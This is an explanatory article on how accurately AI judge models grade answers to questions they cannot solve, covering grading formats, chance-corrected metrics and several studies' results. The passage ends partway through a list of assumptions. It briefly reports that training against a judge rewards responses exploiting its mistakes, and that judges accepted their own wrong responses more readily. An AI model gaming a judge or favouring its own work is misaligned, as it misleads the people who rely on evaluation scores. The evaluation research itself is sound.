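# How accurately AI judges grade problems they cannot solve themselves

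## How an AI judge grades, and what changes when it cannot solve the problem

An AI judge is a language model that grades another language model's work. It reads a question and a response, then returns a verdict such as "correct" or "incorrect". Developers use judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and the questions often have no answer key. Without a key, the judge has to decide on its own whether a response is correct, even for questions it would answer incorrectly.

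Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions for testing chat assistants, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The standard formula gives half the absolute value of −3 − 3, which is 3. The answer key, which GPT-4 wrote, has 3 where −3 should be, so the two terms cancel and the area comes out as 0. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found the error while checking the benchmark's keys by hand and reported it in *No Free Labels*. A judge that takes 0 as the correct answer will reject a response of 3 and accept any response that repeats the error, whether the 0 came from a faulty key or from the judge's own attempt at the problem.

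### What judges are for

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes three uses of AI judges. Benchmarks use them to score and rank models. In training, the judge's verdict can serve as the reward, so the model learns to produce more of what the judge accepts. When a system answers a question, it can sample many responses and keep the one the judge rates highest. For example, the judge in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) ranks eight candidates per question.

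The harm from a wrong verdict depends on how the judge is used. On a benchmark, it shifts a score, and errors in opposite directions may partly cancel. In selection, it can discard a correct candidate answer. Training is probably the worst case, because the model learns from each wrong response the judge accepts. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) warn in *Competence, Not Accuracy* that using a judge in a training loop creates pressure towards responses that exploit its mistakes.

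Much of the early confidence in AI judges came from a study by Zheng and colleagues, in which GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. But the human raters chose the answer they preferred, mostly on open-ended questions such as a request for a travel blog post. GPT-4's agreement with them is therefore weak evidence that a model can grade a calculation.

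### Single and pairwise grading, with and without a reference

In single grading, the judge sees one response. Zheng and colleagues had it assign a score, while Krumdick and colleagues had it choose between two words because they cared only about correctness. In pairwise grading, the judge sees two responses and picks the better one. Comparisons tend to be steadier than absolute scores when the judge model changes, but the number of comparisons grows quickly as models are added. For ten models, single grading takes ten verdicts per question, while comparing every pair takes 45.

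Pairwise judges also tend to favour whichever response comes first. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 two very similar answers and then swapped them, it gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. The usual remedy is to run every pair in both orders. Krumdick and colleagues count a changed verdict as a tie, while Tan and colleagues count it as wrong, so the same score can mean different things in the two studies.

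Either format can include a reference answer in the prompt, which changes the judge's task considerably. When Krumdick and colleagues provide a reference, they tell the judge that the reference is always correct and to start by comparing the response against it. The judge's task is then to decide whether the two texts agree. When they provide no reference, they simply ask the judge to identify any mistakes. In this setup, known as reference-free judging, the judge has to work out for itself what a correct answer is and grade the response against that.

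A reference can come from an expert, another model, or the judge itself. In the last case, the judge solves the question in a separate call and then receives its own solution as the key, which is called an own-answer reference. This is one form of solve-first judging, which covers any procedure in which the judge works out an answer before giving a verdict. The prompt still presents the reference as correct, but this is true only if the judge's solution is correct.

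### Chance levels and error rates

A judge with no ability can still get a respectable score, so every score should be reported with its chance level. In single grading, random guessing is right half the time. If 80 of 100 responses are correct, a judge that accepts every response is right 80% of the time.

In pairwise grading with one right and one wrong response, a coin flip scores 50% if the judge sees each pair once. If the judge must be right in both orders, a coin flip scores 25%, and a judge that always picks the first response scores zero. Tan and colleagues also give credit for one right verdict plus one tie, so a judge that picks at random among "first", "second" and "tie" would score one in three. When a judge must pick one response from eight and two are correct, a random pick succeeds 25% of the time.

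An accuracy figure combines two kinds of error. A false accept is a wrong response that the judge calls correct, and a false reject is a correct response that it calls wrong. Suppose a judge grades 100 responses, 80 of them correct. It accepts 76 of the correct ones and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. Its false reject rate is 4 in 80, or 5%, and its false accept rate is 12 in 20, or 60%. Its accuracy is 84%, only 4 percentage points higher than if it had accepted every response.

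Balanced accuracy deals with this by averaging the judge's accuracy on correct responses and its accuracy on wrong ones. Here the two are 95% and 40%, so balanced accuracy is 67.5%, and a judge that accepts every response drops to 50%. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that judges should be chosen by this figure. In one of their cases, two judges looked for rule violations in 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which were violations. The judge that missed 43% of the violations had a plain accuracy of 90%, compared with 85% for the judge that missed 24%. Their balanced accuracies were 75% and 81%, respectively.

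The theoretical argument shows how much a judge shrinks the real difference in accuracy between two models. The difference is multiplied by the share of correct responses that the judge accepts minus its false accept rate. For the judge above, that factor is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35. Two models that really get 80% and 60% of questions right would score 88% and 81%, so a 20-point gap becomes a 7-point gap.

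Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for luck in another way. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement with the true labels and *p*ₑ is the agreement to expect by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

The example judge accepts 88 of 100 responses. If it accepted the same share at random, its verdicts would match the labels with probability 0.88 × 0.80 + 0.12 × 0.20 = 0.728. Its kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.728) / (1 − 0.728), or about 0.41, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

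Kappa has a catch, though, which matters for this subject in particular. Let the same judge, with the same two error rates, grade a harder set on which only 20 of the 100 responses are correct:

| Measure | 80 of 100 responses correct | 20 of 100 responses correct | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84% | 51% | 50% |
| Balanced accuracy | 67.5% | 67.5% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0 |

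Kappa more than halves on the second set only because the mix of responses has changed, since the judge is no worse. Other models often fail the questions that a judge cannot solve, so part of any drop in kappa between solved and unsolved questions may come from the mix of responses.

Some judges return a score instead of a verdict. These judges can be measured by AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a random correct response gets a higher score than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. If two correct responses score 9 and 6 and two wrong ones score 7 and 3, the correct response scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scoring would get 0.5 on average. For a judge that outputs only "correct" or "incorrect", AUC equals balanced accuracy.

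Chen and colleagues show that AUC can mislead when it pools responses to different questions. For example, an easy question might have nine correct responses and one wrong one, while a hard question has one correct and nine wrong. A judge could give every response to the easy question the same high score and every response to the hard question the same low score, without reading any of them, and its pooled AUC would be 0.90. When responses are compared only within the same question, its AUC falls to 0.5, which is no better than chance. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* avoids this problem by comparing correct and wrong candidates only within each pool of eight.

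### What "the judge can solve it" means

Solving accuracy, written *c* in formulas, is how often a judge gets questions right when it answers them itself. Judging accuracy is how often its verdicts are right. Researchers often relate the two by sorting questions into those the judge can solve and those it cannot, but they do not all use the same criterion.

Krumdick and colleagues take one response per question from the judge model and have experts grade it, counting a right final answer as wrong if any step was wrong. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, sample 64 responses per question and record the pass rate, the share that reach the right final answer. Using a single response takes less compute but is noisier, because a question that a model gets right 80% of the time will be labeled unsolved one time in five.

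On multiple-choice questions, a model can guess the right answer without solving the problem. Suppose it can work out 600 of 1,000 four-option questions and guesses at the other 400. It will get about 100 of those right. A study that checks only the chosen option will count them as solved, so the model's solving accuracy will appear to be 70%, and one in seven of its "solved" questions will be luck. This makes any difference between solved and unsolved questions harder to detect. Sampling each question repeatedly exposes most of the lucky guesses, because random guessing is right only about 25% of the time. It does not expose them when the model picks the same option every time and happens to be right, but reading the model's reasoning might.

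Solving a question alone is different from working it out while looking at someone else's response. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the two separately, and expect that a response that includes its reasoning will sometimes help the judge reach an answer it would not have reached alone. Seeing a response can also make the judge less accurate. Zheng and colleagues give an example of an elementary maths question that GPT-4 could solve when asked separately but still misgraded.

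Two more measures come from comparing the judge's own answers with its verdicts. The shared-error rate is the probability that, when a response is wrong, the judge's own answer is the same wrong answer. In the triangle example, this happens whenever the judge and the response both answer 0. If it happens for 8 of 20 wrong responses, the rate is 40%. The solve-to-judge gap is the share of questions solved by the judge on which it still gives the wrong verdict. If it gives 6 wrong verdicts on 50 solved questions, the gap is 12%.

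### Two intuitions about solving and checking

Tan and colleagues built their benchmark on the expectation that a model that struggles to answer a question consistently will also struggle to tell its good answers from its bad ones. They took questions that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and paired a right response with a wrong one. Chen and colleagues go further, arguing that a judge without a reference answer can only find the truth through its own ability to solve the problem, so grading amounts to solving the question again and seeing whether the answers match.

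The opposite intuition, that checking an answer is easier than finding it, is at least as old. Finding the prime factors of 8,633 takes some searching, but confirming that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. Recognizing a fact can likewise be easier than recalling it, which *The Future of Facts* (2026) links to the psychology of memory. People may fail to recall a name and still pick it out of a list. For reasoning, *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) gives the usual argument that a solver has to discover a whole coherent chain of deductions, while a checker only has to test whether each step in a given chain holds.

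Results in computer science partly support the second intuition. When a question has exactly one correct answer, anyone who can solve it can also check a response by comparing it with their own answer. Someone who can only check responses may have to try candidates one at a time, which can take impractically long. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) concludes that producing the answer is harder than checking it in this case, provided P ≠ NP (the widely held conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find). When many answers are acceptable, checking can be harder than solving. For example, anyone can produce two graphs that differ in structure by giving them different numbers of edges, but checking whether an arbitrary pair differs can be hard. These results concern the best possible procedure, so they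 do not guarantee that a particular language model will carry out an easy check correctly.

A model can learn to check solutions it cannot produce. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), a small model learned to check Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a network that visit every point once. It accurately told correct cycles from wrong ones, even though it could not produce a single correct cycle itself. But the model had been trained on this task, while most AI judges are only given a prompt.

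*Hard2Verify* (2025) is closer to ordinary judging. Three models checked the steps of their own solutions to hard maths problems, and the share of steps they judged correctly was consistently higher than the share that were correct. Approving every step would have made the two shares equal, so the result shows only that the models judged more accurately than that. Where most steps were wrong, rejecting every step would also have been more accurate than approving every step.

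Which of the two intuitions holds seems to depend on whether the question offers a quick way to test an answer. Chen and colleagues limit their claim to questions with a single answer and no outside evidence, and they say it understates the judge's ability where checking the units or one step of a proof is enough. The triangle question allows such a test. The points (0, 0) and (3, 3) lie on the line *y* = *x* and (−1, 1) does not, so the area cannot be 0, and a judge can reject the faulty key without calculating the area. But to accept 3, the judge needs the calculation or something equivalent to it.

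### When the graded model is stronger than the judge

None of this matters much on easy questions, because the judge can solve nearly all of them. The problem arises with new models that can solve more than the judge. Suppose a judge solves 70 questions out of 100 and a new model solves 85. At least 15 of the new model's right answers are to questions the judge gets wrong. Those answers are the improvement the evaluation is supposed to detect. If each question has one right answer, a judge that only compared responses with its own answers would mark all of those right answers wrong.

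Strong models also make errors that are harder to spot. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models (GPT-4o and open models from 2024 and early 2025) grade one another's responses. When the graded model was stronger, judges caught far fewer of its wrong responses and recognised its correct ones only slightly more often. Choosing a better judge helps, but there may not be one for the newest model.

Evaluators can collect a few expert labels and use them to correct the judge's bias across a large number of responses. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no such correction can cut the number of expert labels needed by more than half. An evaluation that would need 1,000 labels without a judge would still need at least 500 with one.

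## Testing a judge on the questions it gets wrong itself

A developer can measure how much accuracy a judge loses on problems it cannot solve by having it answer the questions as well as grade answers to them. The developer then compares the judge's grading accuracy on the questions it solved with its grading accuracy on the questions it failed. This requires a trusted answer to every question, so the developer has to make the comparison on a labelled sample before using the judge on questions that have no answer key.

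### How to run the test

1. Collect questions with trusted answers, and gather responses to them from several models other than the judge. Label each response correct or wrong.
2. Have the judge answer every question in a separate call, without seeing any of the responses. Sample several answers per question, and count the question as solved if most of them are right.
3. Have the judge grade every response, using the prompt and format it will have in real use.
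4. Sort the verdicts by whether the judge solved the question and by whether the response was correct, and work out judging accuracy in each of the four groups.
5. Calculate a confidence interval for each group.

Four groups are necessary because a single accuracy figure for each part can exaggerate the loss. Suppose a judge grades 100 responses to questions it solved, 80 of them correct, and 100 responses to questions it failed, 20 of them correct:

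| Questions | Correct responses accepted | Wrong responses rejected | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 76 of 80 (95%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 90% | 82.5% |
| Unsolved | 16 of 20 (80%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 48% | 60% |

Plain accuracy falls by 42 percentage points and balanced accuracy by 22.5. Plain accuracy falls more because this judge is worse at rejecting wrong responses than at accepting correct ones, and the unsolved part has four times as many wrong ones. Even if the judge had still accepted 95% of correct responses and rejected 70% of wrong ones on the unsolved questions, its plain accuracy there would have been only 75%.

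These figures are uncertain because the groups are small. The judge accepted 16 of 20 correct responses to unsolved questions, or 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 92%. If several models answer each question, their responses will tend to be right or wrong together, which makes the real uncertainty even larger. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) account for this in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* by resampling whole questions, each with all of its answers, and repeating the calculation 10,000 times.

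The questions also have to be hard enough, because a judge that solves 97 out of 100 leaves only three in the unsolved part. For *LiveBench*, White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) aimed for tasks that the best models get right 30% to 70% of the time, which would put plenty of questions in both parts. Their questions include problems from recent high-school maths competitions and zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses a few clues to work out who stands where in a line. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 48% in the maths category and 54% in reasoning, so if it were the judge, about half the questions in those categories would be ones it had failed to solve.

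White and colleagues scored every answer against an objective key rather than using AI judges, because they held that judges fail on hard questions. In a zebra puzzle, for example, the final answer is a single word, such as a person's hobby, and a judge that sees only this word cannot check it against the clues without solving the puzzle. No model scored above 70% on the benchmark in 2024. Testing a judge from 2026 requires newer and harder questions, and White and colleagues planned for this by replacing about a sixth of theirs at each update, starting with the oldest and easiest tasks.

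### Finance questions with expert labels

Krumdick and colleagues ran the test using human experts' answers as the standard. Financial analysts wrote 80 two-turn conversations, or 160 questions, and spent about an hour writing and checking each question and its answer. In one conversation, a company leases telephones for two years, paying $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each year. The question asks how the lease affects the company's accounts after nine months. The lease costs $21,000 in total, or $10,500 a year, so the correct expense is nine-twelfths of $10,500, or $7,875, although the company has paid only $3,000 so far.

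The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench after rewriting the answer keys. Fifteen of the original 40 keys, including the one with the triangle error, either had a wrong answer or reached the right one by invalid reasoning. Six models, ranging from the small Gemma 2 2B to GPT-4o, then answered all 200 questions, and each of the 1,200 responses received three human grades. Dropping the 14% on which the graders reached no clear verdict left 1,036 responses for single grading and 604 pairs for pairwise grading.

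Five of the six models also served as judges. The sixth, Gemma 2 2B, too often failed to return a verdict in the required format. Each judge could reason before giving its verdict, and its final verdict was the majority of five runs. By the experts' grades, GPT-4o solved 68% of the finance questions and 75% of the MT-Bench questions, leaving about 60 unsolved in total. Yi 1.5 34B, the weakest solver among the judges, solved 36% and 65%.

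Each judge graded under three main conditions: no reference, its own answer as the reference, and a human-written reference. The table gives Cohen's kappa for single grading, with 95% confidence intervals, from the 2026 revision of the study.

| Judge | No reference, solved | No reference, unsolved | Own answer, solved | Own answer, unsolved | Human reference, solved | Human reference, unsolved |
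|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 ± 0.07 | 0.16 ± 0.14 | 0.52 ± 0.06 | 0.13 ± 0.15 | 0.59 ± 0.06 | 0.81 ± 0.13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 ± 0.09 | 0.13 ± 0.06 | 0.54 ± 0.08 | 0.23 ± 0.11 | 0.74 ± 0.07 | 0.69 ± 0.10 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 ± 0.10 | 0.03 ± 0.05 | 0.47 ± 0.07 | 0.03 ± 0.11 | 0.67 ± 0.07 | 0.56 ± 0.12 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 ± 0.11 | 0.18 ± 0.10 | 0.29 ± 0.07 | 0.14 ± 0.10 | 0.43 ± 0.09 | 0.65 ± 0.08 |
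| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 ± 0.10 | 0.08 ± 0.07 | 0.37 ± 0.10 | 0.21 ± 0.10 | 0.54 ± 0.09 | 0.57 ± 0.08 |

Without a reference, four of the five judges did far worse on the questions they had failed than on those they had solved. The fifth, Yi 1.5 34B, judged both sets about equally poorly. A human-written reference removed most of the gap. Having one also mattered more than model size. Over all questions, Qwen 2.5 7B with a human reference reached a kappa of 0.63, compared with 0.47 for GPT-4o without one.

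Part of the drop between the solved and unsolved columns could come from the mix of correct and wrong responses, but the human-reference columns help to rule this out as the main cause. On its unsolved questions, GPT-4o graded the same responses with and without a human reference, so the mix stayed the same, yet adding the reference raised kappa from 0.16 to 0.81. GPT-4o could evidently grade these responses once it had the answer.

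Pairwise grading gives a second check, because every pair has exactly one correct and one wrong response, so the mix is the same for solved and unsolved questions. Without a reference, GPT-4o's kappa still dropped from 0.78 on solved questions to 0.30 on unsolved ones. Using its own answer as the reference raised kappa to 0.86 on solved questions, where that answer was right, and lowered it to 0.16 on unsolved ones, where it was wrong.

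The study's first version, from March 2025, had different pairwise figures. With no reference, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.51 ± 0.07 on questions it had solved and 0.28 ± 0.15 on questions it had not. With its own answer as the reference, the figures were 0.78 ± 0.06 and 0.14 ± 0.17, and with a human reference they were 0.86 ± 0.05 and 0.80 ± 0.10. The revision mainly raised the reference-free figure for solved questions. GPT-4o's agreement with the experts on unsolved questions hardly changed, so the drop from solved to unsolved questions looks larger in the revision.

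The gap is probably a little wider because the judges also graded their own responses, which made up about one in six of the responses they saw. A judge's own response is by definition correct on a question it solved and wrong on one it didn't, so being lenient towards its own work raises its accuracy on solved questions and lowers it on unsolved ones. In the first version of the study, judges accepted wrong responses more often when they had written them, especially with no reference or with their own answer as the reference. Leaving out the judge's own responses avoids this problem.

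### Wrong and irrelevant references

The human references contain full worked solutions, so they might help by being detailed or well written. To test this, Krumdick and colleagues took the questions GPT-4o had solved and varied the reference in the single-grading prompt. An editor made the "wrong" references by changing the answers in human ones while keeping their style. The "random" references belonged to other questions. Another set used GPT-4o's own answers, which the experts had already marked as correct.

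| Reference | Kappa, all questions in the set | Kappa, questions the judge had failed |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.69 ± 0.06 | 0.57 ± 0.08 |
| GPT-4o's answer, verified by experts | 0.61 ± 0.07 | 0.52 ± 0.09 |
| Random | 0.50 ± 0.08 | 0.09 ± 0.10 |
| None | 0.46 ± 0.08 | 0.22 ± 0.09 |
| Wrong | 0.21 ± 0.06 | 0.24 ± 0.09 |

Whether the reference answer was correct mattered much more than who wrote it. A verified answer from GPT-4o worked nearly as well as a human one, even for judges that had gotten the question wrong, and the intervals overlap. A random reference made little difference over the whole set, presumably because the judges could tell it was unrelated to the question. A wrong reference cut kappa by more than half compared with no reference.

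When given wrong references, the judges rejected many correct responses but accepted few wrong ones, because a wrong response rarely made the same mistake as the altered reference. GPT-4o was the only judge that sometimes overruled the reference. For example, when a reference swapped the definitions of annuities and individual retirement accounts, GPT-4o pointed out the error and accepted the correct response, although its prompt said the reference was always correct. A judge needs some knowledge of the right answer to overrule a wrong reference, and it is unlikely to have that knowledge when the reference is its own failed attempt.

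The judges contributed something beyond matching text. Krumdick and colleagues also tried methods that score each response by its similarity to the human reference and pick the higher-scoring one. The best of these used a text-embedding model and reached a pairwise kappa of 0.35. The best reward model, which is trained to predict which response people prefer, reached 0.44 without a reference. Every judge given a human reference did better than both. Krumdick and colleagues have published the expert labels, so developers can run the same comparison on newer judges.

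### How the split can mislead

In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) made the same split with more judges and reached a more sceptical conclusion about it. Eleven judges from the Llama, Gemini, Gemma and Mistral families of 2024 and early 2025 graded responses from three mostly smaller models to 100 questions from each of 21 tasks. Fourteen of the tasks were subjects in MMLU Pro, a multiple-choice test, so each judge graded 4,200 MMLU Pro responses. The basic prompt already told the judge to solve the question step by step before comparing answers, so this was a form of solve-first judging within a single call.

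They measured judging with F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Precision (*P*) is the share of accepted responses that are correct, and recall (*R*) is the share of correct responses that the judge accepts. Then

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

On MMLU Pro, all 11 judges scored much lower on questions they had failed (0.33 to 0.55) than on questions they had solved (0.86 to 0.91).

But F1 can fall like this without any change in the judge. A judge that accepts every response has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of responses that are correct, *p*, so its F1 is 2*p* / (1 + *p*). If 80% of the responses to solved questions and 20% of the responses to unsolved questions are correct, its F1 is 0.89 on the solved questions and 0.33 on the unsolved ones, even though it doesn't distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones in either group.

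The 80% and 20% are only an illustration, because Lin and colleagues do not report the real shares, but the scores it produces are close to some of their results. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest Llama model in the study, had an F1 score of 0.89 on solved questions and 0.33 on unsolved ones. These two scores alone do not show whether it accepted everything.

Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest judges, had the best F1 on the questions it failed itself, at 0.55, and Llama 3.1 405B had the worst. This is probably because a strong judge fails only the hardest questions, which the other models mostly fail too, so very few of the responses are correct and F1 drops. Anyone who chose a judge by this score might end up with the weakest one.

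The scores can also be close to meaningless when a judge gets very few questions wrong. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, F1 on the problems a judge failed to solve ranged from 0 for Llama 3.1 405B to 0.91 for Mistral Large 2. Both models solved nearly all the problems, so a few verdicts could move the score from one end of the scale to the other.

Lin and colleagues then sorted the verdicts into the four groups described above. Most judges graded correct responses more accurately than wrong ones, whether or not they had solved the question. The judges did not reliably reject wrong responses even on MMLU Pro questions they had solved, where they scored between 0.46 and 0.75 on a scale where 1 would mean rejecting every wrong response.

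The cause was a bias towards the verdict "correct". On MMLU Pro, every judge called more responses correct than actually were, by between 11 percentage points (Gemini 1.5 Flash) and 22 (Mistral Large 2). This bias improves accuracy where most responses are correct and reduces it elsewhere. It can also make a weaker judge look better than a stronger one. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite did better than the stronger Gemini 2.0 Flash on correct responses to unsolved questions, where accepting more responses always raises accuracy.

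To separate solving ability from the mix of responses, Lin and colleagues used a partial correlation. For each question, *G* is 1 if the judge solves it, *J* is 1 if the judge's verdict is right, and *A* is 1 if the response is correct. The partial correlation measures how closely *G* and *J* move together once the linear influence of *A* has gone:

*r*(*GJ*|*A*) = (*r*(*GJ*) − *r*(*GA*) *r*(*JA*)) / √((1 − *r*(*GA*)²)(1 − *r*(*JA*)²)).

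Suppose a judge solves half of the questions, and the responses it grades are correct 80% of the time on solved questions and 20% of the time on unsolved ones. It gives the right verdict on 90% of correct responses and 50% of wrong ones, whether or not it has solved the question. Its judging accuracy is then 82% on solved questions and 58% on unsolved ones, entirely because more of the responses to solved questions are correct. The ordinary correlation between solving and judging, *r*(*GJ*), is 0.26. Response correctness has a correlation of 0.60 with solving, *r*(*GA*), and 0.44 with judging, *r*(*JA*). The product of these two is also 0.26, so the partial correlation between solving and judging, controlling for response correctness, is 0.

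For the real judges, the partial correlation was small but rarely zero. Lin and colleagues report 33 values, one for each of the 11 judges on three sets of questions. Of these, 25 were below 0.3 and the other eight were between 0.3 and 0.5. On MMLU Pro, the values ranged from 0.13 to 0.29. The researchers conclude that a model's judging ability is largely independent of its solving ability, at least when it isn't given its own answer as a reference. Giving it that answer strengthened the link considerably.

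That conclusion seems too strong, because when both measures are yes-or-no, a weak-looking correlation can accompany a large difference in accuracy. Suppose a judge solves 70% of questions and gives the right verdict on 80% of responses. A Pearson correlation of 0.28 would then mean that it grades 87% of responses correctly on the questions it solves and 63% on the ones it doesn't.

One of the three question sets, the MT-Bench writing tasks, also has little to do with correctness. Another model had to pick which of two chat answers people had preferred, and the judge had to say whether it picked the right one. "Solving" such a question means sharing the human raters' taste. The MMLU Pro results are a better guide to how judges handle questions with a definite answer.

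Krumdick and colleagues also report F1, and their figures show that it need not be low on unsolved questions. In single grading with no reference, GPT-4o's F1 fell from 0.83 ± 0.03 on solved questions to 0.34 ± 0.13 on unsolved ones. With a human reference, it was 0.86 ± 0.02 on solved questions and 0.84 ± 0.12 on unsolved ones. The mix was identical in both conditions, so it cannot explain why F1 fell sharply only without the reference. GPT-4o did grade worse without a reference on questions it could not solve, though Lin and colleagues are right that the raw gap between solved and unsolved questions overstates the loss.

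### A 2026 test on solar-cell data

These judges are all old by 2026 standards. Han and colleagues tested a much stronger one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, alongside Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, two small open models that run on a single consumer graphics card. The 755 questions are about perovskite solar cells, and one might ask for the median efficiency of all cells made in a certain way. A program calculated every answer from a database of 45,441 device records, so the answer key does not depend on anyone's judgement.

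Six question-answering systems, all built on Qwen3-14B, produced 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct. One system answered from the model's memory, four searched the literature in different ways, and one could also query the database. Han and colleagues did not split the questions by whether each judge could solve them. But Qwen3-14B got only 4.2% right from memory, so when it judges with only the question and the answer, nearly all the questions count as ones it cannot solve.

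The judges worked under three conditions, in which they saw the answer key, the material the system had retrieved (including any database queries and their results), or only the question and the answer. In the table, the ± figures for kappa are standard errors, so a 95% confidence interval is about twice as wide.

| Judge | What the judge saw | Kappa | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Balanced accuracy |
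|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Answer key | 0.982 ± 0.003 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 98.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved material | 0.576 ± 0.024 | 8.9% | 33.2% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Question and answer only | 0.557 ± 0.022 | 11.1% | 30.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | Answer key | 0.673 ± 0.019 | 10.3% | 16.6% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | Retrieved material | 0.226 ± 0.023 | 30.1% | 40.9% | 64.5% |
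| Qwen3-14B | Question and answer only | 0.087 ± 0.016 | 45.7% | 41.1% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Answer key | 0.621 ± 0.018 | 17.0% | 7.3% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Retrieved material | 0.248 ± 0.024 | 25.6% | 44.5% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Question and answer only | 0.112 ± 0.013 | 58.0% | 22.4% | 59.8% |

Claude Opus 5.5 made almost no mistakes when it had the answer key, but without the key it rejected nearly a third of the correct answers. Its accuracy without the key was 84.9%, only 5.3 points above the 79.6% that a judge would score by rejecting every answer. The two small judges scored far below that baseline, at 55.2% and 49.2%.

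The low share of correct answers explains only a little of the fall in kappa. If there were equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, kappa would equal twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. The reference-free kappas would then be 0.58 for Claude Opus 5.5, 0.13 for Qwen3-14B and 0.20 for Qwen3-8B, so the small judges would still be close to chance.

Retrieved material hardly helped Claude Opus 5.5 because a system retrieved at most eight passages per question, too few to confirm a median taken over hundreds of papers. The small judges improved but still graded poorly. Evidence can replace an answer key only if it contains enough information to work out the answer.

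An average score can hide these errors. With the retrieved material, Claude Opus 5.5 estimated that 20.8% of the answers were correct, almost exactly the true 20.4%, because the wrong answers it accepted nearly balanced the correct ones it rejected. A developer who checked only the overall score would have concluded that the judge was excellent.

The errors were also spread unevenly across the six systems. Given only the question and the answer, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers from the system that queried the database, compared with 6% to 11% of those from the systems that searched text. It therefore put that system's accuracy at 66.4% when it was 52.6%. When it also saw the queries, it caught some faults, such as a query that calculated a mean instead of a median, but it still accepted 26.0% of the wrong answers, compared with 0.8% when it had the key.

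Without the key, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly ordered 13 of the 15 possible pairs of the six systems. The small judges did about as well as chance, with eight pairs for Qwen3-14B and nine for Qwen3-8B. Both put the system that relied on memory in first place, although it was by far the worst. Qwen3-14B accepted 67.9% of that system's wrong answers and Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3%. Qwen3-14B also wrote those answers, so the judges may have accepted them because they would have guessed something similar.

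### Where judges reach chance

A judge counts as grading at chance if the confidence interval around its kappa includes 0, although a small test can give this result even for a judge with some ability. In single grading without a reference, Phi 4 graded at chance on the questions it got wrong itself, with a kappa of 0.03 ± 0.05. The other four judges in the study by Krumdick and colleagues scored slightly above chance.

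Which judges beat chance depended partly on the prompt, however. When Krumdick and colleagues repeated the experiment with a differently worded prompt, Phi 4 rose just above chance, with a kappa of 0.08 ± 0.06. GPT-4o and Yi 1.5 34B could no longer be distinguished from chance, at 0.10 ± 0.14 and 0.05 ± 0.06. GPT-4o's interval is wide because it had failed only about 60 questions, so its true kappa could plausibly be zero or above 0.2. Every judge scored below 0.2 on its unsolved questions with both prompts, so a developer has little reason to rely on any of the five for such questions.

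GPT-4o did better when it compared two responses. Its pairwise kappa on questions it got wrong itself was low, at 0.30, but the interval in the study's first version excluded 0. The responses in each pair came from different models and often differed greatly in quality, so GPT-4o could sometimes pick the better one without knowing the answer. This would be harder with two equally polished responses.

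Both kappas are also higher than a judge would get if it only compared responses with its own wrong answer. If each question has one correct answer, such a judge would reject every correct response, and its kappa on unsolved questions would be 0 or below. Real judges must therefore detect other signs of quality, such as a calculation that contradicts itself.

A stronger judge can grade a hard set of questions well above chance overall but do no better than chance on some of them. Without the answer key, Claude Opus 5.5 had an overall kappa of 0.557. On questions that asked it to compare two materials or describe a trend over several years, its kappa was 0.09 or less, which Han and colleagues describe as no better than chance. With the key, its kappa was 0.90 on comparisons and 0.92 on trends. The answers to these questions depend on medians from hundreds of papers, and a wrong answer may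 look as reasonable as a right one.

Even on questions that required a lookup in a single paper, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 35.0% of the wrong answers without the key, and still accepted 30.0% when it saw the retrieved passages. Papers often report several cells, including controls and earlier versions, so an answer can quote a real efficiency figure for the wrong cell. A developer who plans to use a judge on several types of question should therefore test it separately on each.

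## Predicting how well a judge can grade from how often it can solve

Measuring a judge's accuracy directly requires responses that someone has already labelled. It would take less work to see how often the judge answers questions correctly and calculate from that how well it can grade. Chen and colleagues derived a formula for this while studying systems that improve an AI agent by repeatedly rewriting its instructions and keeping a new version only if it scores better on test questions. These systems normally use an answer key for scoring, and the researchers wanted to know in advance whether a judge could replace it.

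### The re-solving model

The formula rests on three assumptions about a judge that has no reference answer:

1. The judge works out its own answer, which is right with probability *c* and does not depend on the response it is grading.
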